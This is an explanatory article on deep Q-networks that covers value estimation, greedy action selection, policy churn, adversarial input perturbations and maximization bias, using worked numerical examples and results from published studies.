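# Deep Q-networks and greedy action selection: how value estimates go wrong and what that means for using learned policies

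## What a deep Q-network learns and how it chooses actions

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much long-run reward will follow each action available in a given situation. A program that uses one usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the rewards that follow its own choices rather than from examples labelled with the correct answer. Researchers at DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013 on a handful of Atari video games, and in 2015 *Nature* published the version that most people now mean by the name. Because the estimates determine the agent's behaviour almost directly, the method is simple to use, but errors in the estimates can lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

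### States, actions and values

A warehouse robot, for example, might have two states, charged battery and low battery, and two actions in each state, working and recharging. Working on a charged battery earns a reward of 19 points and leaves the battery low. Recharging earns nothing and fills the battery. Working on a low battery earns 30 points for one last long job, after which the robot shuts down and the episode ends.

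A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each one earns, usually giving later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets that weight. We multiply a reward one step ahead by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the robot's 19 points are worth 17.1 if they come one step later. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q∗ is the usual symbol for the Q-value under the best possible policy.

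The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over any randomness. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the robot, whose environment has no randomness, this gives four equations with one solution.

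| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | work | 19 | low | 19 + 0.9 × 90 = 100 |
| charged | recharge | 0 | charged | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| low | work | 30 | none | 30 |
| low | recharge | 0 | charged | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |

When the robot's battery is low, working earns an immediate reward of 30 points and recharging earns none. But recharging has the higher action value, 90 against 30, so the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, recharges. This policy is optimal here, and it needs no model of how batteries drain because the four action values already account for future rewards.

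Solving the equations requires knowing the rewards and the transitions in advance. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins set out in a 1989 thesis, finds the values from experience alone, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, recounts. It keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

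The step size α sets how far each update moves an entry towards its target. In this example, α = 0.5 and every entry in the robot's table starts at zero. The robot first works with a charged battery, so the target is 19 + 0.9 × 0 = 19 and the entry rises to 9.5. It then works with a low battery, which ends the episode, so the target is just 30 and that entry rises to 15. The 0 in the first target was the table's own estimate for the low-battery state, which had not yet been trained. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. Over repeated updates, it carries information about a distant reward back to earlier actions, one step at a time.

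In the table, working on a low battery now has a value of 15 and recharging has a value of 0. A robot that always chose the higher-valued action would strand itself in every episode and never learn what recharging leads to, so the agent has to keep trying actions that look inferior. According to the textbook chapter *RL q learning*, the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if every state-action pair keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

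### From a table to a network

A table is unworkable for a video game because there are too many possible screens, and what the agent learns about one doesn't carry over to another that differs by a single pixel. DQN replaces the table with a neural network whose weights, written θ, apply to all states. The network takes a description of a state and outputs one value per action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) chose this layout in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* because some earlier designs also took the action as input and so needed a separate pass through the network for each action. With one output per action, a single pass gives all the values, and finding the maximum is trivial.

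Their input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and they had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The method does not require images. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) uses a small network that takes 13 numbers as input and outputs four action values.

While it learns, the agent follows the ε-greedy rule, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest output. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1, where every action is random, to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it at 0.1 after that.

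Each step produces a transition (s, a, r, s′), which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent stores the most recent million or so transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this. First, each transition can be used in many updates. Second, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order is inefficient. Third, without the buffer, the current policy determines the next training data. If moving left looks best, the data fill up with scenes from the left of the screen, and if the preference then flips, so do the data, which can trap learning in a loop. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research blog post by the developers, reported that performance deteriorated severely when they turned replay off.

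For each sampled transition the training procedure computes a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

If the episode ended at s′, the target is r alone. The target differs from the Q-learning target only in the minus sign on θ, which marks the target network, an older copy of the Q-network whose weights stay fixed for a while. With a single network, the target would move at every step. All states share the same weights, so an update that raises the value of one state tends to raise the values of similar states, including the next state on which the target depends. The 2013 algorithm computed targets from its current weights, and the 2015 version added the separate copy.

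Now for one update with numbers. Give the robot a battery gauge. At 62 per cent charge it works, earns 19 points and ends up at 31 per cent. Some time later this transition comes out of the buffer. For the state at 31 per cent the target network outputs 40 for working and 80 for recharging, so

y = 19 + 0.9 × max(40, 80) = 19 + 72 = 91.

The current network outputs 85 for working at 62 per cent, which is 6 below the target of 91. The squared loss, (y − Q)², is 36. A step of gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which might raise the output from 85 to 85.3. The procedure treats 91 as a constant, so the gradient accounts only for changes in the output, not in the target. The loss does not include the output for recharging at 62 per cent, because the robot did not recharge there, but that output will also shift a little because it depends on many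 of the same weights.

Many implementations use the Huber loss instead of the squared error. For an error e, it equals ½e² when |e| is at most 1 and |e| − ½ when |e| is larger. The error of 6 then gives a loss of 5.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the error is the same for errors of 2, 6 and 600, so one wildly wrong target cannot change the network much. *Feasibility-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for O-CU and O-DU Mapping in 6G O-RAN* (2026), which places the software components of a mobile network on virtual machines, trains its DQN with this loss.

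At regular intervals, the procedure copies the current weights into the target network. The settings vary widely between problems. Those in the first column below come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016), which closely followed the 2015 set-up.

| Setting | Atari games | Vehicle charging |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four 84 × 84 frames | 13 numbers |
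| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Steps between copies to the target network | 10,000 | 100 |

### Two uses of the maximum

The maximum over actions does two jobs in all this. In training it sits inside the target, where it supplies a number: the value of the best-looking action in the next state, according to the old weights θ⁻. When training is over it turns the network into a policy,

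π(s) = argmax Q(s, a; θ),

where argmax means the action at which the maximum occurs. This step is called policy extraction. It reads an action off the current weights and ignores the number that came with it. Adding 50 to every output in a state would leave the greedy action there unchanged, but the same 50 in the target network would raise the targets of preceding states by 45.

A policy based on a Q-network does not have to be strictly greedy. Facebook used a DQN to decide whether to send or drop a notification, and according to Rawat, the probability of sending it rose with the gap between the values of sending and dropping. The published Atari scores also come from a nearly greedy policy. In their standard tests, van Hasselt and colleagues had the agent choose random actions 5 per cent of the time, partly to vary the course of play.

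### Whose behaviour, and whose data

Q-learning and DQN calculate the target of 91 as if the robot recharges at 31 per cent, even if a random exploratory choice made it work instead. They learn the value of the greedy policy from data collected by another policy, the behaviour policy, which makes them off-policy methods.

An on-policy method learns the value of the policy the agent is following. The usual example is SARSA, a 1994 algorithm whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. If the robot did work at 31 per cent, SARSA's target would be 19 + 0.9 × 40 = 55. Rawat illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off while exploring. SARSA's value estimates include the effect of those random missteps, so it learns a path further inland. Each route suits the policy its method evaluates,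 but Q-learning's is the right one only if the agent stops exploring once the policy is in use.

DQN always learns from behaviour that differs from its current policy, because the transitions in its buffer come from older versions of its weights.

Whether learning is online or offline is a separate distinction. An online learner keeps acting while it trains, so it keeps collecting data on the results of its latest policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts. DQN on Atari is off-policy and online, but the same update can also be computed from a fixed log. The first version of Facebook's notification policy trained entirely on records from the previous system, and the company later retrained it daily on data from the policy's own decisions.

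### The Atari suite and its scores

Much of the experimental evidence about DQN comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) presented a software interface to hundreds of these games for testing agents meant to handle many different tasks. DeepMind's researchers used seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015, and later papers often use 57. The agent receives the screen, the score and the list of joystick actions, and the designer must use the same settings for every game. In 2013, DQN outperformed all previous approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

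The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so the standard training run of 50 million steps covers 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead (less than seven seconds) counts for 37 per cent of its full value. During training, every positive reward is clipped to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This keeps the size of the errors similar from game to game, but it also prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. The network's values are therefore discounted sums of clipped rewards and are not directly comparable with game scores.

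Since a good score is 20 in one game and 50,000 in another, researchers convert raw scores to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score from random play and "human" is the score of a professional games tester, so 0 means no better than random play and 100 means equal to the tester. For Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, van Hasselt and colleagues list 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN, which gives 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and far apart, DQN scored no points.

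The formula can exaggerate DQN's performance when the human tester barely beats random play. In Video Pinball the tester scored 17,298 points and random play 16,257, so the denominator is small and DQN's 42,684 becomes more than 2,500 per cent. A few games like this raise the mean, which was 241 per cent across the 49 games. The median was 93.5 per cent and is the better guide. DQN's raw score was higher than the tester's in 23 games. Rawat puts the number at 29, which fits the scores only if 75 per cent of the human level is enough to count.

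Scores also depend on the test conditions, so two Atari scores can be safely compared only when both come from the same protocol. The figures above come from five-minute games that open with up to 30 idle moves to vary the start slightly. When games began from positions that a human expert had reached and ran for up to 30 minutes, DQN's median was 47.5 per cent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how widely evaluation methods varied as the suite became popular.

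By 2026 DQN is an old method with many variants, used where an agent has to pick from a short list of options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of mobile-network control, describes value-based methods as a natural fit for scheduling and configuration choices, and the vehicle-charging and server-placement systems above make similar choices. The commercial cases that Rawat documents date from 2018 and 2019. They include Facebook's notifications, advertising bids at Alibaba, and product prices on Alibaba's Tmall marketplace.

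## How an error in the values becomes a wrong action

A greedy policy depends only on the order of the action values in each state. Shifting every value by the same 50 therefore doesn't change the robot's actions, but a much smaller error can if it affects the values unequally. For the warehouse robot with a charged battery, working is worth 100 and recharging is worth 90. If a network outputs 94 and 96 instead, each value is wrong by only 6, but the robot recharges a full battery. This earns nothing and leaves the robot in the same state, where the network outputs the same two values, so it keeps recharging forever.

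The robot loses more than the 10-point gap between working and recharging in the table of optimal values. The 90 is the value of recharging once and then acting optimally, but the robot recharges at every step, so it loses 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which adds up to 100, everything it could have earned.

### How much a greedy policy can lose

There is a limit to the damage. Suppose every estimate, written Q̂(s, a), lies within ε of the optimal value Q∗(s, a). (Here ε is the size of an error, not the exploration probability in the ε-greedy rule.) In some state s, let a∗ be the best action and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

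Q∗(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a∗) − ε ≥ Q∗(s, a∗) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because b has the highest estimate. Taking b once and then acting optimally therefore costs at most 2ε. But the policy is greedy in the next state too. If L is the largest loss from any starting state, it consists of at most 2ε now and at most γL later. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to

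L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

The online chapter *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short proof of this kind, adapted from Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). Singh and Yee tightened a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. They offered the bound as a partial justification for using approximate values, since it means that small errors cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad.

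Rawat presents a slightly smaller bound, 2γε/(1 − γ), for policies that use one value per state. Such a policy needs a model of the environment to look one step ahead. The model provides the immediate reward, so the error enters only through the next state's value, which is multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 198 times the error, compared with 200 times for action values. DQN has no model, so the factor of 200 applies.

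A very simple problem reaches this limit. An agent has a single state and two actions, one of which gives a reward of 0.2 each time while the other gives none. With γ = 0.99, always taking the rewarded action is worth 0.2/0.01 = 20. Taking the other action once and then switching is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. Suppose the first estimate is 0.1 too low and the second 0.1 too high, errors of about half a per cent. Both estimates are then 19.9, and the greedy rule has to break a tie. If the agent picks the unrewarded action, it faces the same tie at the next step and picks that action again. It therefore loses the full value of 20, which equals the bound, 2 × 0.1/0.01.

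Most errors do much less damage. If the agent met this choice only once, the wrong action would reduce its return by 0.2. The bound is so loose in practice because it covers the case where the agent repeats the mistake at every step. In Atari training, with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all true values lie between −100 and 100. An error of 1 then gives a bound of 200, which is already the largest possible loss. Also, ε is the largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure for a video game. Training reduces an average error on the sampled transitions, which can be small while a few errors elsewhere are large.

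### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values in a state. If the true gap is more than 2ε, errors of at most ε cannot change the greedy action. The robot's gap is 10 with a charged battery and 60 with a low one, so errors of up to 6 can change its greedy action only when the battery is charged.

Action gaps tend to be small when an agent acts often, because one action changes little and the next can usually undo it. An action in an Atari game lasts a fifteenth of a second. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) also studied an agent that must balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. The agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. They stored the values on a coarse grid in which one cell covered 36 degrees of direction, while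 a single step usually changed the direction by less than a fifth of a degree. With ordinary Bellman updates, the early policies circled the goal without reaching it.

The optimal value of an inferior action, such as the robot's 90, is calculated as if the agent will take that action only once, but a greedy policy that wrongly ranks it first will take it on every visit. Their remedy, a "consistent" Bellman update, changes the target when an action leads straight back to the same state, using the value of that same action instead of the maximum. For recharging a full battery this gives Q = 0 + 0.9 × Q, so Q = 0. The robot's gap grows from 10 to 100, while its other three values stay the same. Errors of 50, rather than 5, would now be needed to produce a tie. On the bicycle, policies trained with the new update balanced earlier in training and reached the goal sooner.

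In a video game, the same screen seldom appears twice in a row. For DQN, Bellemare and colleagues therefore turned to Advantage Learning, which Baird had proposed in 1999, and put it in a new form. It lowers the usual target y in proportion to how far the action's current value falls below the best one:

y′ = y − α [ max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. For the highest-valued action the bracketed term is zero, so its target does not change. With α = 0.5, the robot's value for recharging a full battery goes from 90 to 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 85, then to 90 − 0.5 × 15 = 82.5, and settles at 80. Its gap from the highest-valued action doubles from 10 to 20. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α).

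Early in training, the highest-valued action may be the wrong one, and Advantage Learning then lowers the value of the right one. Bellemare and colleagues proved that Advantage Learning still ends with an optimal policy when a table represents every value exactly. The proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for those is experimental. The researchers trained DQN with and without Advantage Learning on 60 Atari games, with ten runs of each. Advantage Learning scored significantly higher on 37 games and lower on one. In a separate comparison under the original DQN settings, the median improvement was 8.4 per cent and the mean 27 per cent.

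It is less clear that the larger gaps caused the higher scores, because Advantage Learning also produced lower and more realistic values on a game of Space Invaders. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that it reduces maximization bias, the upward bias that arises when the same noisy estimates are used both to choose an action and to evaluate it. Researchers still build on the method. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) incorporates it into another update rule and judges the result by whether it preserves the optimal policy and widens the gap.

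### Policy churn

If many gaps between action values are small, ordinary training updates should flip many greedy actions. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how many in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. For states from the replay buffer, they compared the current network's greedy actions with the target network's when the target network was exactly one update behind. They found rapid change, which they named policy churn.

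"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" reports tests of two agents on 15 Atari games. In Double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects for overestimated values, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states. In R2D2, a larger recurrent agent that collects data from 192 actors in parallel, the figure was about 6 per cent. The agents differ in network, optimiser, batch size and several other respects, so the effect does not seem to depend on any of those details. A full DQN run has around ten million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

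Measurements show that about one update is enough to change a deep Q-network's greedy action in 10 per cent of states. Few people in the field expected this. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take, the median answer was 1,000.

The greedy actions also keep changing after the agent has stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, when play was arguably optimal, each update still changed about 5 per cent of them. Many of these changes must cancel out. For R2D2, the policy after 100 updates usually differed from the original in 20 to 60 per cent of states, not much more than after 20 updates. This is consistent with the greedy action flipping back and forth in some states and hardly changing in others.

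Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn one at a time. The agent's data keep changing as its policy changes, so after 50 million frames they froze the policy that collected the data and kept training a copy of the network. Churn stayed high. They then removed the effect of moving targets by replacing the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns from the recorded games, and churn was similar. They also tested whether the greedy action was switching between joystick actions that do the same thing. When they gave R2D2 three copies of every action, the switches did not concentrate among the copies.

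The depth of the network did make a large difference. When the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that training could only reweight fixed features, churn fell dramatically. An update to a deep network shifts the values of all actions in all states, including those outside the batch, and the updates are noisy. They think these two effects together explain the churn, and that neither is enough on its own. As a rough comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for an average image only about ten times during training.

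Advantage Learning also reduced churn substantially as the action gaps grew, which is more direct evidence for the gap's role than the game scores. Further evidence comes from Catch, a toy game with a paddle and a falling ball, which is small enough that the exact optimal values can be computed. Late in training, churn was concentrated in states where the true gap was zero, and the critical actions flipped less and less often. An agent can therefore have a high rate of churn and still play very well. The true gaps are unknown for Atari games, so nobody knows how much of the 9 per cent is harmless.

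Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn helps by making the agent try different actions. They trained Double DQN with no random actions after the first 2 per cent of training, and in many games it still learned well. In another test the agent acted with the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, and performance sometimes fell. When they removed both the random actions and most of the churn, learning collapsed in most games. A changed policy can lead to consistently different behaviour for a while, whereas the next greedy action often undoes a single random action.

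An agent may not need all of its churn. Using a separate acting network that changed only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. Advantage Learning, which has lower churn, also trained successfully without random actions. R2D2 relied more on random actions than Double DQN did, and without them its exploration apparently suffered in about half the games.

Later work has treated churn mainly as a problem. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argued that unintended changes in the values bias the next update, which then causes further changes. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of transitions at each step and adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on them:

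penalty = λ × average of (Q_now − Q_previous)²

Adding the method to Double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, reduced both the drift in the values and the number of changed greedy actions. It also raised scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. These results are compatible with churn helping exploration, since a small part of the usual churn seems to be enough.

### What churn means for a saved network

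Saving the weights stops the churn, so the same input then always leads to the same greedy action. But in states with small gaps between action values, that action depends on exactly when training stopped. At the rates above, two copies of a Double DQN saved one update apart would choose different actions in about 9 per cent of states.

Freezing the weights can also make an error permanent. During training, Double DQN updates its network once every four actions. A robot whose network outputs 94 for working and 96 for recharging would probably not stay stuck for long, because a later update would reverse the order. If someone saves the network while the order is wrong, the robot recharges a full battery until somebody intervenes. The agent's record during training is therefore weak evidence about the saved policy, because many different networks produced that record. Similarly, checks of individual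 decisions are weak evidence about a network that has since been trained further, even briefly.

The performance of the whole policy can also change during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that the last policy in a training run can perform much worse than the best one from the same run, so it matters which saved network is used. Their experiments used an actor-critic method, which trains a separate policy network, so the size of the effect may differ for DQN.

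Separate training runs produce different policies for a similar reason. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on a chain of states where the values of two actions differ only slightly. Over 500 runs, a strict argmax produced 168 different policies, while a planner that tolerated near-ties of up to 0.03 produced 12. The estimates varied just as much in both cases, but with the strict argmax, even a small difference could change which action was chosen.

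Another approach replaces the argmax with probabilities that change smoothly with the values, so that actions with nearly equal values are chosen about equally often. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the policies from two runs stay close if the randomness of action selection in each state is proportional to the disagreement between the runs' Q-values. Because the values from a second run are not available during training, they used the disagreement between two networks trained side by side instead. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering final performance, although learning was somewhat slower.

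### Small changes to the input

A slight change in the input can also flip a fixed network's greedy action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, tested this on four Atari games. Their attack uses the network's gradients to find the pixel changes that most reduce the preference for its chosen action. Each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range, or one grey level, which is far too little for a person to notice. They compared a standard DQN with CAR-DQN, their own version trained to withstand such changes.

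| Game | Standard DQN, normal | Standard DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, normal | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 49,456 |

In Pong, the standard agent went from winning every point to losing every point. Li and colleagues also calculated the share of frames in which they could prove that no attack of this size would change the greedy action, using a type of guarantee from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). This share was zero in all four games for the standard DQN, while for CAR-DQN it was 76 per cent in RoadRunner and at least 97 per cent in the others.

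These are worst cases found by deliberate search, and ordinary sensor noise is usually much milder. Li and colleagues compare the two on a simulated hopping robot controlled by PPO, a method without an argmax over Q-values. Random noise lowered its score from 3,081 to 2,923, while the most effective attack of the same maximum size lowered it to 79. The robust training also has limits, as CAR-DQN's score in RoadRunner fell to 15,592 with changes of up to 5/255.

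Li and colleagues point out that a change of one grey level hardly ever alters which action is best. The greedy action can still flip because the network's values can change sharply between two nearly identical images. The risk of a flip depends on both this sensitivity and the action gap. If changing the input by a distance d moves each output by at most k × d, the greedy action cannot change as long as d is smaller than the network's action gap divided by 2k. Multiplying every output by ten would multiply both the gap and k by ten, so it would not make the greedy action any more stable.

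The largest error matters under attack, as it does in the bound on the greedy policy's loss. Li and colleagues trained some agents to reduce the average Bellman error, the mismatch between a value and its target. They trained otherwise similar agents to reduce an approximation of the largest error over small input changes. Both played RoadRunner well under normal conditions, but under attack the agents trained on the average error scored 0 and those trained on the largest error scored 48,230.

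Other methods work on the gap directly. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, add random noise to the input and average the resulting Q-values, which smooths out sharp changes. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action keeps its place for any input change smaller than

(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 the safe distance is about 0.13σ, and with 0.9 and 0.5 it is about 0.64σ. More noise does not always help. As *CROP* (2021) explains, a larger σ makes the values smoother but also brings the top two closer together.

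Wang and colleagues therefore train the network to widen the gap between the top two values, with a penalty whenever they are too close. When they added this penalty to the usual DQN loss, the Q-values became too high and training was unstable, so they train two networks instead. The first estimates the values in the usual way, and the second learns to imitate the first network's choices with wider gaps and selects the actions. In their experiments, the guaranteed return under attack was up to twice that of earlier methods.

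## Why taking the maximum inflates the values

Unbiased estimates are right on average because their high and low errors cancel, but the highest of several is usually too high. Suppose two actions are each worth 50 points, and each estimate is either 45 or 55 with equal probability, independently of the other. The maximum is 55 in three of the four equally likely combinations and 45 only when both estimates are low. The average maximum is therefore 52.5, although neither action is worth more than 50.

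This upward shift is the maximization bias. It doesn't harm the choice between these two actions, since they are equally good. But DQN's training target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), includes the maximum value itself, so on average the target uses 52.5 instead of the correct 50.

The size of the bias depends on how the errors are related. If both estimates are 45 or both are 55, with equal probability, the average maximum is 50 and there is no bias. If one is 45 whenever the other is 55, the maximum is always 55. The outputs of a Q-network share most of their weights, so their errors are probably related, but it is hard to tell how strongly.

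### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, that alternative turns out to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be the true value of an alternative and V̂ its estimate. If c is the alternative with the highest estimate and b is the one that is truly best, then

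V̂(c) − V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because no alternative is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of c. The last expression is zero on average because the estimate for b is unbiased, so neither of the other two can be negative on average. The first expression is the disappointment, and the middle one compares the highest estimate with the value of the best alternative.

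Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the maximum of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased only if the option with the highest estimate is always one of the truly best. Researchers face the same problem when they test many settings of an algorithm and report the best result. In one case that van Hasselt cites, a classifier with a true error rate of 50 per cent appeared to have an error rate of 41.7 per cent after such a search.

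Smith and Winkler calculated the average disappointment for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all the alternatives are equally good, it is 0.56 for two alternatives, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the true values differ, as the table shows for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. The figures come from their 2007 correction, because an error in their simulation had made the originally published disappointments too low (for example, 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of 1).

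| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The inflation is therefore largest when all actions are equally good, so it does little harm to a single decision. In Q-learning, however, the inflated value of a state also raises the values of the actions that lead there, and the choice between those actions may matter a great deal.

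### How large the inflation is

Thrun and Schwartz first analysed the bias in Q-learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They assumed that all m actions in a state are equally good and that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere within a given range. For a range from −1 to 1, the average inflation can be derived in a few steps.

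1. Rescale each error e to u = (1 + e)/2, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The largest of the m rescaled errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xᵐ.
3. The average of the largest is the area under 1 − xᵐ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1).
4. Undoing the rescaling gives 2m/(m + 1) − 1 = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

When the errors lie between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by an average of 1/3 with two actions, 0.6 with four, and about 0.89 with the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick. If the errors lie between −ε and ε, these figures scale by ε. The training target then multiplies them by γ.

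Thrun and Schwartz also showed that the bias is largest when all actions have equal values. If the best action's value is so much higher than the others that the error ranges do not overlap, the bias is zero. The warehouse robot's action values with a charged battery are 100 and 90, so errors of up to 5 produce no bias. Errors of up to 8 overlap slightly and make the maximum 0.14 too high on average. If both actions were worth 100, the same errors would make it 2.67 too high. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, and much smaller in games with only a few good moves.

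Random errors are not essential. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to errors from any source. It has three assumptions:

- All m actions in the state have the same optimal value V∗, and there are at least two of them.
- The errors of the m estimates add up to zero.
- The average squared error, C, is greater than zero.

Then

max Q(s, a) ≥ V∗ + √(C/(m − 1)).

The bound holds for every set of errors that meets the assumptions, and therefore also on average, even if the errors depend on one another. To see why, suppose the largest error is M. Because the errors add up to zero, the sum of their squares is largest when m − 1 of them equal M and the last equals −(m − 1)M. That sum is m(m − 1)M². The actual sum is mC, so mC cannot exceed m(m − 1)M², and M must be at least √(C/(m − 1)).

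For instance, with four actions and C = 3, the bound is 1, and the errors 1, 1, 1 and −3 reach it exactly. The bound falls as the number of actions grows only because it describes this unusual pattern, in which one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high. With independent errors, the inflation grows with the number of actions. The second assumption also limits the result, because it excludes cases where the maximum is too low, such as when a network undervalues every action in a state by 10.

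Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that taking the maximum can inflate values even without noise. In their example, ten actions had equal true values in any given state, and they fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few states. Each action's data lacked a different pair of neighbouring states, so the ten curves differed. At almost every state, the highest of the curves was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the samples but strayed further from the true values between them, which made the overestimation worse. A flexible network can therefore overestimate values too, especially where it has little data.

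More data reduces the errors that come from random rewards. *ADDQ*, a paper on correcting Q-learning's bias, considers a problem with a single choice among k actions. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that after n episodes the overestimation is at least of the order

σ√(k log k) / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Four times as many episodes halve this expression, while more actions raise it, partly because each action receives a smaller share of the episodes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, observed the second effect in a problem where every action was worth zero and rewards had a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest value was further above zero with 80 actions than with 20.

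### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

An inflated target raises the value of one action. That value may then be the maximum in the target for an earlier action, where it brings its inflation with it and the new maximum adds more. Let c be the inflation that each maximum adds and B the inflation already present in the next state's values. After another update the inflation is γ(B + c). It stops growing when

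B = γ(B + c), or B = γc / (1 − γ).

With four equally good actions and errors between −1 and 1, taking the maximum overestimates the value by an average of c = 0.6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the inflation is 0.594 after one backup (one step of passing values back to an earlier state), about 5.7 after ten and about 37.7 after a hundred. It eventually settles at 0.99 × 0.6 / 0.01 = 59.4, compared with 5.4 for γ = 0.9.

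This simplified worst case assumes that all four actions are equally good in every state, that every backup adds the full 0.6 and that the chain never ends. In a real task, some states have a clear best action, episodes finish, and training averages away part of the error. The calculation still shows why long horizons are risky, since an error of at most one point in each estimate can grow to almost 60.

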